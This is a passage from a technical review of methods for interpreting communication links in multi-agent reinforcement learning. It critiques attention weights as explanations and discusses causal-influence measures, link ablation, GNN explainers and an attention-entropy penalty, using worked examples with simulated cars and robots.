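*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns about this kind of mistake. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently meaningful brain activity, using a standard analysis without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects similar results for neural networks, where several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and checking whether the trained network's results differ by more than the uncertainty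 in the estimates. A partly trained copy, or one with a single block of layers reset, can show where the effect comes from.

Gupta and colleagues' best evidence comes from removing links. When they allowed attention only between an agent's own actions, success fell to the level of methods whose agents choose independently. This shows that the agents need information from one another, as the rules of the game imply, since no agent can tell from its own number whether it is in the top two. But the test removes all the links between agents at once, so it doesn't show whether the particular patterns in the heat maps mean what Gupta and colleagues think.

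### Message sizes on a map of the road

A reading can also rest on what travels along the links. Su, Adams and Beling (2020), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication*, built a system in which a measure of closeness determines the links, attention combines the messages, and the critic gives each agent its own credit. The credit is the critic's estimate for what the team did, minus the average estimate over everything the agent might have done while the others acted the same way:

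A_n = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | o_n) Q(s, a_−n, b).

Here a is the team's joint action, a_−n is the joint action without agent n's part, and b runs over agent n's possible actions. If a car was equally likely to gas or brake, and the critic's values are 5 for gas and 1 for brake, the average is 3, so a car that chose gas gets a credit of 5 − 3 = 2. This credit measures how much an agent's action mattered to the team, not how much its message mattered to a teammate.

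Su and colleagues mapped the average size of the messages that cars sent from each position in Traffic Junction, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues had done for CommNet. Messages from opposite lanes differed in size, and Su and colleagues suggest that this might help a receiver locate the sender. More generally, they conclude that the agents learned meaningful communication strategies.

But the messages hardly affected the outcome. These are success rates:

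| | Easy | Hard | Hard, with twice as many arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Messages and individual credit** | 100% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| **Individual credit only** | 100% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| **Messages only** | 100% | 98.6% | 94.3% |

Each car could see the three-by-three block around it. When training gave each car individual credit, this view was nearly enough, and messages added at most half a point. An untrained network might also produce a similar map, since each car's observation includes its position and route, and different inputs generally produce messages of different sizes.

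Communication made a much clearer difference in Su and colleagues' other task, a production line with two stages of three machines each. As more machines started in random states of wear, the team without messages failed to learn a good policy, while the team with messages recovered. Those messages would have been a better place to look for a strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends testing any communication module by removing, delaying, corrupting or restricting its messages. Researchers who did this first would know which tasks have messages worth interpreting.

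### A graph made by an observer

Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) used an older method in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained a separate network to watch a team and predict what each agent would do next, then examined the links inside that network instead of inside the agents.

Tacchetti and colleagues' main example is Stag Hunt, in which two agents move around an arena with three stags and twelve apples for 32 steps. An agent can collect an apple alone for 5 points, but a stag, worth 10, requires both agents to step on it. The researchers trained agents to play the game, then trained the observer on 500,000 recorded episodes. They used another 2,500 for testing and analysis.

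The observer receives each moment of the game as a graph. Agents, stags and apples are nodes, and each agent has incoming links from the other agent and from every stag and apple. The links start out blank. The observer is a GNN that computes a vector for each link from the nodes at its two ends. It has three blocks, the middle one with a memory, and it predicts an action for each agent.

Tacchetti and colleagues' observer model predicted actions better than several alternatives, including a version with no links between nodes and a model that reduces each relation to a single attention weight. On Stag Hunt, a version of the observer without memory also beat the attention-weight model. They conclude that, at least in this game, a vector describes an interaction better than a weight does.

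They read the graph by measuring the length of each link's vector. The stag or apple with the longest vector best predicted where an agent would move next, and those with the second longest and below were much weaker predictors. The vector linking a stag to an agent got longer when the stag became available and shorter after the agents caught it.

The most interesting link, the one between the two agents, was stronger just before they caught a stag together than just after, and it also rose when a stag became available (p < 0.05). New apples had no detectable effect (p = 0.27). The apples serve as a control, which makes this a much better test than a single heat map. If the link had grown whenever any food appeared, that would have counted against the idea that it tracks cooperation. The link was also stronger when apples were scarce, which Tacchetti and colleagues attribute to competition,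 although the correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation.

They also asked whether one agent was helping or harming the other. For this they trained an observer to predict each agent's total future reward, and compared its prediction with and without the link between the agents:

effect on agent 1 = R̂(with the link) − R̂(without it).

Deleting an input that a network has always had can make it behave strangely, so Tacchetti and colleagues trained the observer on equal numbers of graphs with and without the link. The effect was positive around the capture of a stag, when the agents should be helping each other most.

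The number measures a teammate's effect relative to a typical teammate, because the observer still expects one without the link. Suppose the teammate is near a stag half the time, and agent 1 can expect 30 points in that case and 20 otherwise. Without the link, the observer should predict 25, so the teammate's effect is +5 or −5 and averages zero. A teammate who always helped by the same amount would also get zero. The method therefore estimates only whether a teammate is in a better position than usual, not whether agent 1 would be worse off alone.

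Tacchetti and colleagues also built the observer into the agents, so that each could predict its teammates' moves while learning. In Stag Hunt these agents scored above 25 points after about 600,000 training steps, whereas ordinary agents needed about a million. Even so, a link in the observer's graph doesn't necessarily mean that one agent is attending to another. Agent 2's position might help the observer predict agent 1's move because both set off for the same stag earlier, even if agent 1 is now ignoring agent 2.

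*Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), a study of vehicles, suggests that a second observer might produce a different graph. It estimated how much each surrounding road user helped or hurt a network's prediction of a vehicle's path. Within one trained network the estimates were stable, with most road users consistently helping or consistently hurting over five rounds of predictions. Across five networks trained from different seeds, the estimates varied about as much as a random baseline. Tacchetti and colleagues' control with apples doesn't address this, so it would be sensible to also train several observers on the same 500,000 episodes.

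Their agents could not send messages. Each could see the whole arena and reacted to what the other did, so a communication graph of the team would be empty at every step, even as the agents helped each other catch stags. Because the method needs only a record of behaviour, Tacchetti and colleagues suggest applying it to sports, animals and people. Someone could also run it on a team that does communicate and check how often the links it finds match the links the agents use.

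## Does a heavily weighted link show that one agent influenced another?

An attention weight is part of the receiver's calculation, while influence depends on whether the receiver would have acted differently without the message or with a different one. Heavy weights and strong influence may well occur together, but the formulas don't guarantee it.

### Heavy weights with little behind them

Suppose car 1 adds up the evidence for braking and brakes if the total is above 0.3. At a weight of 1, car 2's message would add 0.1 and car 3's would add 5. Car 1 gives car 2 a weight of 0.9 and car 3 a weight of 0.1, so the total is 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59 and car 1 brakes.

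| | Car 2 | Car 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Attention weight** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Effect of the message at full weight** | 0.1 | 5 |
| **Contribution (weight times effect)** | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| **Total if zeros replace the content** | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| **Total if the link is cut and the other weight rises to 1** | 5 | 0.1 |

A drawing would have a thick arrow from car 2 and a thin one from car 3, but only the loss of car 3's message makes car 1 stop braking. In the last row, cutting car 2's link raises the total to 5, because car 3 then gets all the weight. Car 2's message did very little by itself, but it reduced the weight on car 3's message. If car 1 needed a total above 1 to brake, cutting car 2's link would make it brake, but replacing the content of car 2's message with zeros would not. So whether car 2 influenced car 1 can depend on how we remove its message.

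A heavily weighted message may also never change. If car 2 sends the same vector at every step, whatever it observes, and car 1 always gives it a weight of 0.9, the message works like a constant built into car 1's network. Deleting it might well change what car 1 does, but car 1 can't respond to anything car 2 sees or decides through that link.

When two senders send identical messages, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the combined message. Suppose car 1 receives the same content v from cars 2 and 3 and different content v_4 from car 4, with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The combined vector is 0.8v + 0.2v_4, and it stays the same if cars 2 and 3 swap weights. A drawing of the graph would show car 2 as three times as important as car 3 before the swap and the reverse after it, but car 1 would behave the same way. This can happen in TarMAC, where the signature that determines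 the weight is separate from the content. In a GAT, senders with identical content generally get identical weights, because the weight and the content both come from the same transformed state.

Even when the messages differ, the weights can often vary without changing the decision. Car 1 only chooses between gas and brake, so its weights affect the decision through one number, the probability of braking. With 19 senders, the weights must sum to 1 and produce that probability. These two conditions on 19 numbers usually leave 17 dimensions in which the weights can vary.

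### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Language researchers have argued about this since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text, give each word an attention weight and make a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

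Neither was reliably true. Jain and Wallace ranked the words by weight and by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word. On film reviews, the agreement between the rankings (Kendall's τ, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect) was 0.37, so they put roughly 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was only about 0.1 when the task was to tell posts about hockey from posts about baseball. The weights agreed similarly weakly with the effect of deleting each word in turn.

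In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace shuffled networks' attention weights, which often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative ones on "was", but the network's score was 0.01 both times.

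Agreement was much higher, at 0.65 on film reviews, in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The main network used a bidirectional LSTM, which computes each word's state from the whole text, so the weight on "waste" applies to a state that may contain information about every other word. I expect the same problem with agents that have a memory. Car 2's state contains what other cars sent it earlier, so a weight on car 2's message may partly be a weight on information from car 3.

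Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand. In a working network, a trained component computes the weights, and it might never produce those alternatives. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternatives separately for each text, which left a lot of freedom because the reviews averaged 179 words and each led to a single yes-or-no answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

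Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of attention, and at least two would also work for teams of agents. One is to train the network with equal weights and see whether it does worse. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so those data can't show whether attention weights explain the network's output. When the task was to predict diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. By this test, the weights in DICG-DE are worth studying, because it did worse on Traffic Junction with equal weights. The links in HIBCG's simulated battles are not, because removing all the messages left the scores unchanged.

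The other test is to train a complete second network to make the same predictions with weights as different as possible. For film reviews, the second network's predictions differed from the first's by only 0.014 on average, while its weights were more than halfway to the greatest possible difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple network that looks at words one at a time. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the second network's weights. So the original weights did emphasise words that are informative by themselves, even though another network could make nearly the same predictions with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should make people cautious about looking for one true explanation in the weights. For a team, the equivalent would be to train a second one to copy the first team's actions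 with very different weights. If that worked, a heat map from the first team would show only one of several ways to produce the same behaviour.

It's unclear how far the results about text apply elsewhere. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the evidence comes from text classification, where random weights do little harm, whereas equal weights substantially damage machine translation. It also mentions a more basic objection, that a causal explanation requires changing one variable while holding the rest fixed, and nobody can do this with attention weights in a network.

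Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argued that the formal case against attention as an explanation is wrong. They separate out the effective part of the attention table and find that it has a causal role in predictions on context-dependent language tasks. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, still describe the question as contested. For their own GNN, designed to be interpretable, they chose static attention because a single ranking of senders for all receivers is easier to read.

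### Following the weights along every path

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, think that people have been reading the weights of GNNs badly. The usual practice is to average a link's weight over all the rounds. Their method, GATT, follows the link along every path by which it can reach the output. For the output of node v after L rounds, the score of the link from j to i is

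φ_v(i, j) = Σ_m [ A(L) ⋯ A(m+1) ]_vi · A(m)_ij,

where A(m) is the table of attention weights in round m, with receivers as rows. For the last round, the product in brackets is 1 if i is v and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the cars exchange two rounds of messages. Car 1 gives car 2's message a weight of 0.9 in the first round. In the second, it gives 0.25 to car 2's new message and 0.25 to its own state, which now contains the first message. The link from car 2 to car 1 scores

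0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

These numbers come from Shin and colleagues' example. If we add a link from car 3 to car 2 with a weight of 0.9 in both rounds, car 3's second message reaches car 2 too late to affect car 1. Its first message reaches car 1 only through car 2, so the link scores 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Plain averaging wrongly ranks this more distant link higher, with a score of 0.9, compared with 0.575 for the link from car 2.

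To test the scores, Shin and colleagues took trained networks on seven datasets, weakened one link at a time, and measured how much the confidence of the prediction fell. The table shows the correlation between that fall and a link's score, for networks with two rounds:

| | GAT, all paths | GAT, average | GATv2, all paths | GATv2, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cora** | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
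| **Pubmed** | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Wisconsin** | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Following the paths makes a large difference for GAT. For GATv2, the correlation was at most 0.27 on every dataset, with either two or three rounds. GATT was much better at identifying which links would flip a GATv2 prediction, but its design favours links near the output, which may explain some of its success. Switching to GATv2 so that receivers can rank senders differently may therefore make the weights harder to interpret.

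I'm also not sure the test is fair to lightly weighted links. Shin and colleagues worried that deleting a link would give the network an input unlike anything in its training, so they set the link's score to zero before the softmax instead. In the opening example, cars 2 and 3 would have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 if their scores were 2.2 and 0. Setting car 3's score to zero then changes nothing, although car 3's message decided the outcome. Setting car 2's score to zero makes the weights equal and raises the total from 0.59 to 2.55. The test can reduce a heavy weight a lot but a light one hardly at all, so its results will tend to show that heavy weights matter.

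A link may not have a single weight to interpret. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, the weight that one agent gives another depends on who the neighbours are and what they have just signalled, so the weight of a link "cannot, in general, be uniquely inferred". Averaging the weights over episodes nevertheless gave nearly the same answer as recording them when all the neighbours signalled the same thing. The two methods distributed roughly 1% of the median agent's weight differently, and about 4% for the agent where they disagreed most. The ambiguity therefore hardly matters in that system, probably because the weights depend mostly on who the sender is. In Traffic Junction, the weights should depend much more on where the cars are, and an average would hide that. Even perfect agreement between two averages of the same weights would not show that the weights measure influence.

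### Messages that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues, who distinguished positive signalling from positive listening, showed how easily agents can end up sending informative messages that have no effect.

In their experiment, two agents played a game with new random payoffs in every round. Both could see all the payoffs. Each sent the other one symbol from a small set, and then they acted at the same time. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

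SC = Σ p(a, m) log( p(a, m) / ( p(a) p(m) ) ).

The measure is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. It was 0.20 with two actions per agent, 0.51 with four and 0.54 with eight, compared with almost zero for random messages. In the two-action game, one agent clearly used its symbols to announce its next move. Most people would conclude that the agents had learned to communicate.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, replacing every message with a random symbol before it arrived. These agents could not have learned anything from each other's messages, but their speaker consistency was 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60, and they earned about the same reward as before.

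Messages correlated with actions because each agent computed both from the same internal layers. Those layers learn to sort situations by the best action, so a message computed from them reflects that sorting even if the message part is never trained. When Lowe and colleagues gave the agents separate networks for messages and actions, speaker consistency fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02. TarMAC agents also compute both from one internal state, so a correlation between a car's messages and its moves is not evidence that other cars use the messages.

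The agents had little reason to listen. Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an opponent's action, and these did about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message. Even so, the connections in the agents' networks that took in the messages were about as strong as those that took in the payoffs. (These are ordinary network weights, not attention weights, but the mistake of reading them as importance would be the same.)

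### Measuring influence by changing the message

Lowe and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC). For one message and the receiver's next action, it works like this:

1. Take one situation and hold fixed what both agents observe.
2. For each message m the sender could send, get its probability p(m) from the sender's network.
3. Give each m to the receiver's network, and record the probability p(a | m) of each action a.
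4. Compute the receiver's average behaviour, p(a) = Σ_m p(m) p(a | m).
5. Compute Σ_m p(m) Σ_a p(a | m) log( p(a | m) / p(a) ), and average the result over many situations.

Suppose car 2 is equally likely to send "coming" or "stopped". Car 1 brakes with probability 0.9 after "coming" and 0.2 after "stopped", so it brakes with probability 0.55 on average, and the CIC is 0.28. If car 1 braked with probability 0.55 after either message, the CIC would be zero, whatever weight car 1 gave the message.

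CIC also avoids the objection that attention weights can't be changed on their own. It changes the message and lets the network recompute everything that depends on it, including the weights, as would happen if the sender had sent something else.

Steps 1 to 4 have to happen within one situation. An earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, pools the messages and actions from many games before checking whether they are connected. Suppose "coming" makes car 1 brake if car 2 is crossing its path, and accelerate if car 2 is close behind. If both situations are equally common, the pooled data show no connection, even though car 1 reacts to the message every time.

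Prediction has the opposite weakness, because it can suggest that an agent is listening when it isn't. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict a predator's action from the messages that predator has received, and counts higher accuracy as stronger listening. But two predators near the same prey will both move toward it, so one's message may predict the other's move even if the other ignores the message.

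In Lowe and colleagues' own games, CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of cases with two actions, 97.9% with four and 99.9% with eight. They report a minimum of 1.386 for two actions, which is the logarithm of the number of possible messages (four), but the formula above would give zero, so only the distance from the minimum is informative.

CIC can understate the influence of rare messages. If car 2 sends "coming" 99% of the time and car 1 reacts as before, the CIC drops from 0.28 to 0.013, even though the rare message still changes car 1's behaviour completely. A constant message scores exactly zero, which seems right. But an emergency warning sent once in a hundred steps will score almost nothing, even though its link may be the most important in the graph. To detect such links, one would also have to measure the largest effect of any message.

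The cars in most of these systems send lists of numbers, so nobody can test every possible message. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a sample of the messages the sender actually sends and tracking their effect on the receivers for several steps. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends CIC to all of a speaker's previous messages. The method runs the listener's network through the same observations and actions with the messages and with zeros in their place, then compares the two sets of action probabilities. It also trains the listener to increase this difference. That can help agents start communicating, but a high score is weaker evidence that messages are useful if training has rewarded it directly.

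*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of what CIC would add. Three agents, one of them blind, search a 10 by 10 grid for prey. In one episode, agent 1 finds the prey at step 9 and broadcasts, and at step 10 the blind agent turns around and heads toward it. The blind agent couldn't have seen the prey, which suggests that the message influenced it, but this is a single case. Replaying step 10 with a message that agent 1 sent before it found the prey would show whether the blind agent would have turned anyway. The paper also reports how much reward the team gains when communication is on, but that measures the effect of the whole channel, not of the link between these two agents.

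### What removing links can miss

The simplest test of a link is to remove it and see whether the receiver acts differently. This test can miss influence when messages are redundant. Suppose cars 2 and 3 both see a stalled car at the crossing and both tell car 1, which brakes if it gets either message. Removing either link alone changes nothing, so testing the links one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though car 1 hits the stalled car if both are removed.

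Testing every combination of messages takes a lot of computation, since nineteen senders form 171 pairs and 524,288 possible subsets. Starting with no messages and adding each one on its own takes less. In this example, either message alone makes car 1 brake, so this test detects the influence of both. But if car 1 goes ahead only when both neighbours confirm that they are stopping, neither message has an effect alone, and the test misses both. Removing either message from the full set would reveal its influence, so it seems sensible to test both adding and removing messages.

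The receiver may also have the information already, from its own observations, as in Lowe and colleagues' games, or from memory. If car 2 reported the stalled car to car 1 at step 9 and repeats the report at step 12, removing the later message probably won't change what car 1 does. We could conclude that car 1 didn't need the message at step 12, but not that it ignores car 2.

Removing messages can also exaggerate their influence. Lowe and colleagues warn that a team may fail when zeros replace its messages, even if the messages contained nothing useful, because the zeros are unfamiliar. They recommend comparing a team trained with communication to one trained without it. But *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* notes that the extra capacity of a communication channel may help agents learn even if they don't communicate. Retraining also can't show the influence of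 a particular link, because the new team may coordinate differently. To test a particular link, replacing a message with another from the same sender seems better than replacing it with zeros.

### Traffic that the graph leaves out

All these tests start from a link in the graph, but a message can affect a receiver without one. In MAGIC and GA-Comm, for instance, car 2 can affect which cars car 1 hears from even if there is no link from car 2 to car 1.

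Hu and colleagues point out that a dynamic graph requires a channel between every pair of agents, even if the graph has few links. The time gate in their system, CommFormer, opens or closes without using any messages, so a closed gate rules out more influence than a missing link in MAGIC does.

Someone with access to MAGIC's code could measure this hidden route by changing car 2's message in the input to the Scheduler, which chooses the links, but not in the input to the Message Processor, which delivers the content. Any change in car 1's action would then come through the choice of links.

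Influence can also pass through an agent's memory, and the opinion-dynamics experiments suggest that this effect is large. Without memory, the agents were much less accurate on two static networks, where they hear from the same neighbours repeatedly. Accuracy fell less on a network whose links keep changing. The attention weights at any one step can't show this influence, because memory isn't a sender and gets no weight.

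Influence that passes through a relay is even harder to read from the weights. GATT can trace a message from car 3 through car 2 to car 1 by multiplying weights, but only if the whole relay happens before the agents act. If it takes several time steps, the message passes through car 2's memory, which has no weight to multiply by. In the opinion-dynamics study, 100 agents whose only goal was to agree developed relays like this. Signals spread from the most central agent to its neighbours, and from them to the edge of the network. The agents were close to full agreement after three steps, while the best of three hand-written rules took ten. An agent at the edge may give all its weight to its neighbours, and the drawing will not show that the opinion came from the centre.

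*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) distinguishes decisive listening, where a message changes the receiver's action, from communicative listening, where it changes the receiver's next message, and private listening, where it changes something internal to the receiver. Car 2 in a relay may listen only communicatively, driving as it would have anyway. A test that looks only at car 2's next action would then wrongly find that car 3's message had no effect. In a simulator, the fix is to change car 3's message at step 9, let the episode continue with the same random numbers, and compare what every car does up to step 12 with the original run.

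## Can an explainer find the links that matter, and can training make them easier to find?

To test a link, someone can remove or change the message and see whether the receiver acts differently. An explainer automates the search for links that a trained network's output depends on, and the links it finds make up the explanation subgraph. Researchers first built explainers for GNNs that classify things like molecules and social networks. Kailas and colleagues applied three explainers to teams of simulated robots, then changed the robots' training to make the explainers work better. Nobody seems to have replicated the study yet.

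### Three ways to pick out links

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, defined an explanation as the small subgraph that tells us most about the network's output. Trying every subgraph would take far too long, so GNNExplainer gives each link a value between 0 and 1 and improves the values step by step:

1. Scale every link by its current value and run the trained network, whose own parameters stay fixed.
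2. Check how probable the original output still is.
3. Adjust the values to make that output more probable, with one penalty on the sum of the values and another on values that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1.

The search starts over for every prediction, so for a team it runs at every time step. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes convexity, which neural networks don't have, but they found that the method usually worked anyway.

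GraphMask, from Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, makes a yes-or-no choice for each link. A small network looks at the sender's state, the receiver's state and the message m, and outputs a gate z. The receiver then gets

m̃ = z m + (1 − z) b,

where b is a learned stand-in for a dropped message. Schlichtkrull and colleagues added b because a GNN that has always received many messages can become unstable when most of them vanish. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the change in the network's output below a limit.

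GraphMask's small network learns from many examples and doesn't have access to the final prediction when it sets a gate. This guards against what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias, in which a search finds a small set of links that would have produced the same answer, although the GNN used others. To show the problem, they trained a GNN to predict whether a graph has more links of one colour than of another. If a graph has five black links and three blue ones, a single black link gives the same answer as all eight. GNNExplainer found only 16.8% of the links that mattered, while GraphMask found all of them. A version of GraphMask that searched separately for each example found 26.2%, so most of the advantage came from learning across examples.

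AttentionExplainer is much simpler, because it uses the network's own attention weights as the explanation, without any training. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.attention_explainer* shows that when a network has several heads or layers, AttentionExplainer by default takes the largest weight for each link. Testing it therefore amounts to testing whether people can read the weights directly.

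Ying and colleagues had objected to using attention weights as explanations. In a GNN with several rounds of messages, a link has the same weight whichever node's output we want to explain, even though it may be essential to one node and irrelevant to another. On graphs where the correct explanations were known, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives, which included attention weights. But the objection matters little for Kailas and colleagues' robots, which exchange only one round of messages, so a link into robot 1 can affect only robot 1's action at that step.

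### Scoring an explanation

Nobody knows the right explanation for a robot's action, so Kailas and colleagues scored the explainers by what happens to the output when the graph changes. They ran each network three times: on the full graph G, on the explanation subgraph G_S, and on the complement, which is what remains of G after subtracting G_S. Writing F for the network's output, they used four measures:

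- Positive fidelity, |F(G) − F(G \ G_S)|, is how much the output changes without the explanation. Higher is better.
- Negative fidelity, |F(G) − F(G_S)|, is how much it changes with only the explanation. Lower is better.
- Delta fidelity is positive fidelity minus negative fidelity.
- Unfaithfulness is 1 − exp(−KL(F(G) ‖ F(G_S))). It is 0 if the explanation reproduces the original output distribution and approaches 1 as the two move apart.

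For example, take a car that brakes with probability 0.9 when it gets all its messages, 0.8 when it gets only those in the explanation, and 0.3 when it gets only the rest. Positive fidelity is 0.6, negative fidelity is 0.1 and delta fidelity is 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) = 0.037, so unfaithfulness is 0.036.

The terms "positive fidelity" and "negative fidelity" can also refer to other calculations. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* uses the network's top choice instead of its probabilities. The car would still brake with the explanation alone and would not brake without it, so this calculation would give a positive fidelity of 1 and a negative fidelity of 0.

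### Robots that cannot sense one another

Kailas and colleagues used the three VMAS tasks described earlier (navigation to separate goals, passage through a gap and discovery of a landmark) and removed the robots' ability to sense one another. In the navigation task, for instance, a robot knows only its own position, velocity and goal, so it needs messages to respond to its teammates. This avoids the problem in many other studies, where agents could see most of what the messages contained. But the paper doesn't report how well the teams do without messages, which would show how much they need them.

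They trained teams of three, four and five robots on each task, for nine configurations in all. Every policy has one GATv2 layer, a form of attention in which each receiver can rank senders differently. The communication graph is always complete, and each robot also receives its own message. Each evaluation averages over 50 episodes with random starting positions, and statistical tests support the comparisons.

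This setting is close to ideal for reading attention weights. Agents communicate in only one round, so they can't relay messages, and Kailas and colleagues describe no memory in the policies, so no messages carry over from earlier steps. A good result here wouldn't necessarily hold for TarMAC or MAGIC, which have both multiple rounds and memory.

On delta fidelity, GNNExplainer tended to do best, followed by AttentionExplainer and then GraphMask. GraphMask also tended to be worst on unfaithfulness, but the other two nearly tied, with AttentionExplainer marginally better in five configurations and GNNExplainer in four. In a three-page conference version, Kailas and colleagues call GNNExplainer the best without special training, which is a fair summary only of the delta fidelity results.

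They attribute GraphMask's poor scores to its yes-or-no choices, which can't show that a teammate matters only a little. That is plausible, but the scoring may also be unfair to GraphMask, which was designed to replace a dropped message with the learned stand-in b. The fidelity formulas don't include b, and if the evaluation simply deletes dropped messages, the network receives the kind of input GraphMask was designed to avoid.

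GraphMask easily beat GNNExplainer in the coloured-links test but lost to it here. The two results don't conflict, because the earlier test had a known answer and counted every link the network used, whereas any set of links that reproduces the output does well on negative fidelity and unfaithfulness. If two robots send the same warning, an explanation that includes only one of their links can score perfectly on both measures.

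### A penalty on spread-out attention

Kailas and colleagues then trained new teams with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_PPO + λ H(α), where H(α) = −Σ_j α_j log α_j.

L_PPO is the ordinary loss of the training algorithm, MAPPO, which uses a critic for the whole team. H is the entropy of a receiver's attention weights, which is highest when the weights are equal. A robot that gives four senders a weight of 0.25 each has an entropy of 1.386, and one that gives all its weight to one sender has an entropy of 0. The designer sets λ, which was 10 for navigation and 50 for the other two tasks. Training therefore rewards each robot for concentrating on a few senders, in the hope that it will choose the ones that matter.

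The penalty changed the ranking of the explainers. AttentionExplainer improved on both positive and negative fidelity and beat GNNExplainer on delta fidelity and unfaithfulness. GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask became less unfaithful, but its delta fidelity barely changed because its negative fidelity improved while its positive fidelity got worse. Kailas and colleagues suggest that GraphMask captured more of the important links after the penalty but still missed some, so the links outside its explanation kept enough information to reproduce much of the output.

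An appendix repeats the comparison for three-robot navigation teams at 20%, 50% and 80% of training. GNNExplainer was best without the penalty, and AttentionExplainer was best with it. Both improved as training went on. Someone debugging a half-trained team could therefore use the same methods, though the explanations would be less reliable early in training.

In another appendix, Kailas and colleagues test trained navigation teams at larger sizes, such as going from three robots to four, five or six. AttentionExplainer and GNNExplainer became more alike as team size moved further from the training size. The researchers think the penalty's effect fades because the robots were never trained to concentrate their attention among so many senders. A designer who trains a small team and deploys a large one can't count on the attention weights remaining the better guide to which links matter.

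### What the penalty did to the teams

Kailas and colleagues conclude that the penalty costs little or nothing in performance. This is roughly true of navigation. With five robots, the success rate, which is the share of robots that reach their goals, even rose from 0.80 to 0.90. The passage task is less reassuring:

| | Reward | Success | Episodes without a collision between robots | Steps needed |
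| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **3 robots, no penalty** | 54.5 | 1.00 | 30% | 45 |
| **3 robots, penalty** | 55.6 | 1.00 | 69% | 49 |
| **4 robots, no penalty** | 44.5 | 0.69 | 58% | 120 |
| **4 robots, penalty** | 32.1 | 1.00 | 32% | 120 |
| **5 robots, no penalty** | 37.9 | 0.91 | 11% | 85 |
| **5 robots, penalty** | 33.2 | 0.99 | 22% | 100 |

With four robots, the penalty cut the average reward by 12.4, or 28%. Every robot reached its destination with the penalty, compared with 69% without it, but more episodes included a collision between robots. The drop in reward is unlikely to be due to chance differences between episodes, since the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 with 50 episodes per team. The two teams seem to have learned different ways of getting through the gap, one more cautious than the other.

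In the discovery task, the penalised teams took longer to find the landmark. Teams of three robots took 145 steps instead of 112, and teams of four took 135 instead of 95. These differences are weaker evidence because the number of steps varied greatly between episodes.

The penalty also sped up early learning. After 20% of training, a team of three navigating robots had a success rate of 0.75 with the penalty and 0.22 without it, though the two were about equal by the halfway point. Penalised teams also mostly did better when tested with more robots than they had trained with. Teams trained with five robots and tested with eight had success rates of 0.45 with the penalty and 0.20 without it.

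The paper mentions no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how many of these differences come from the penalty. Fifty episodes of one trained team show how consistently that team behaves, but not whether a second team, trained the same way from another random seed, would behave similarly. The statistical tests have the same limit if they compare episodes. Five training runs of each configuration would help a great deal in comparing both the rewards and the explanation scores.

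### Does the theory explain the improvement?

Kailas and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the penalty. They compare the explanation, whose links have values α_ij, with its complement, whose links have values 1 − α_ij, and measure the distance between them as

D = Σ_ij | α_ij − (1 − α_ij) | = Σ_ij | 2α_ij − 1 |.

They hypothesise that a larger distance D gives better explanations, because the explanation and what is left over would then share less. They prove that D is smallest when all the weights are equal and entropy is highest, and that D is larger when each robot gives all its weight to one sender. Since D and negative entropy are both convex, they conclude that lowering entropy increases D.

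That conclusion doesn't follow. Two convex functions can share a lowest point and still move in opposite directions elsewhere. For one receiver with N senders, including itself, the formula simplifies to

D_i = N − 2 + 4 · max(0, a − ½),

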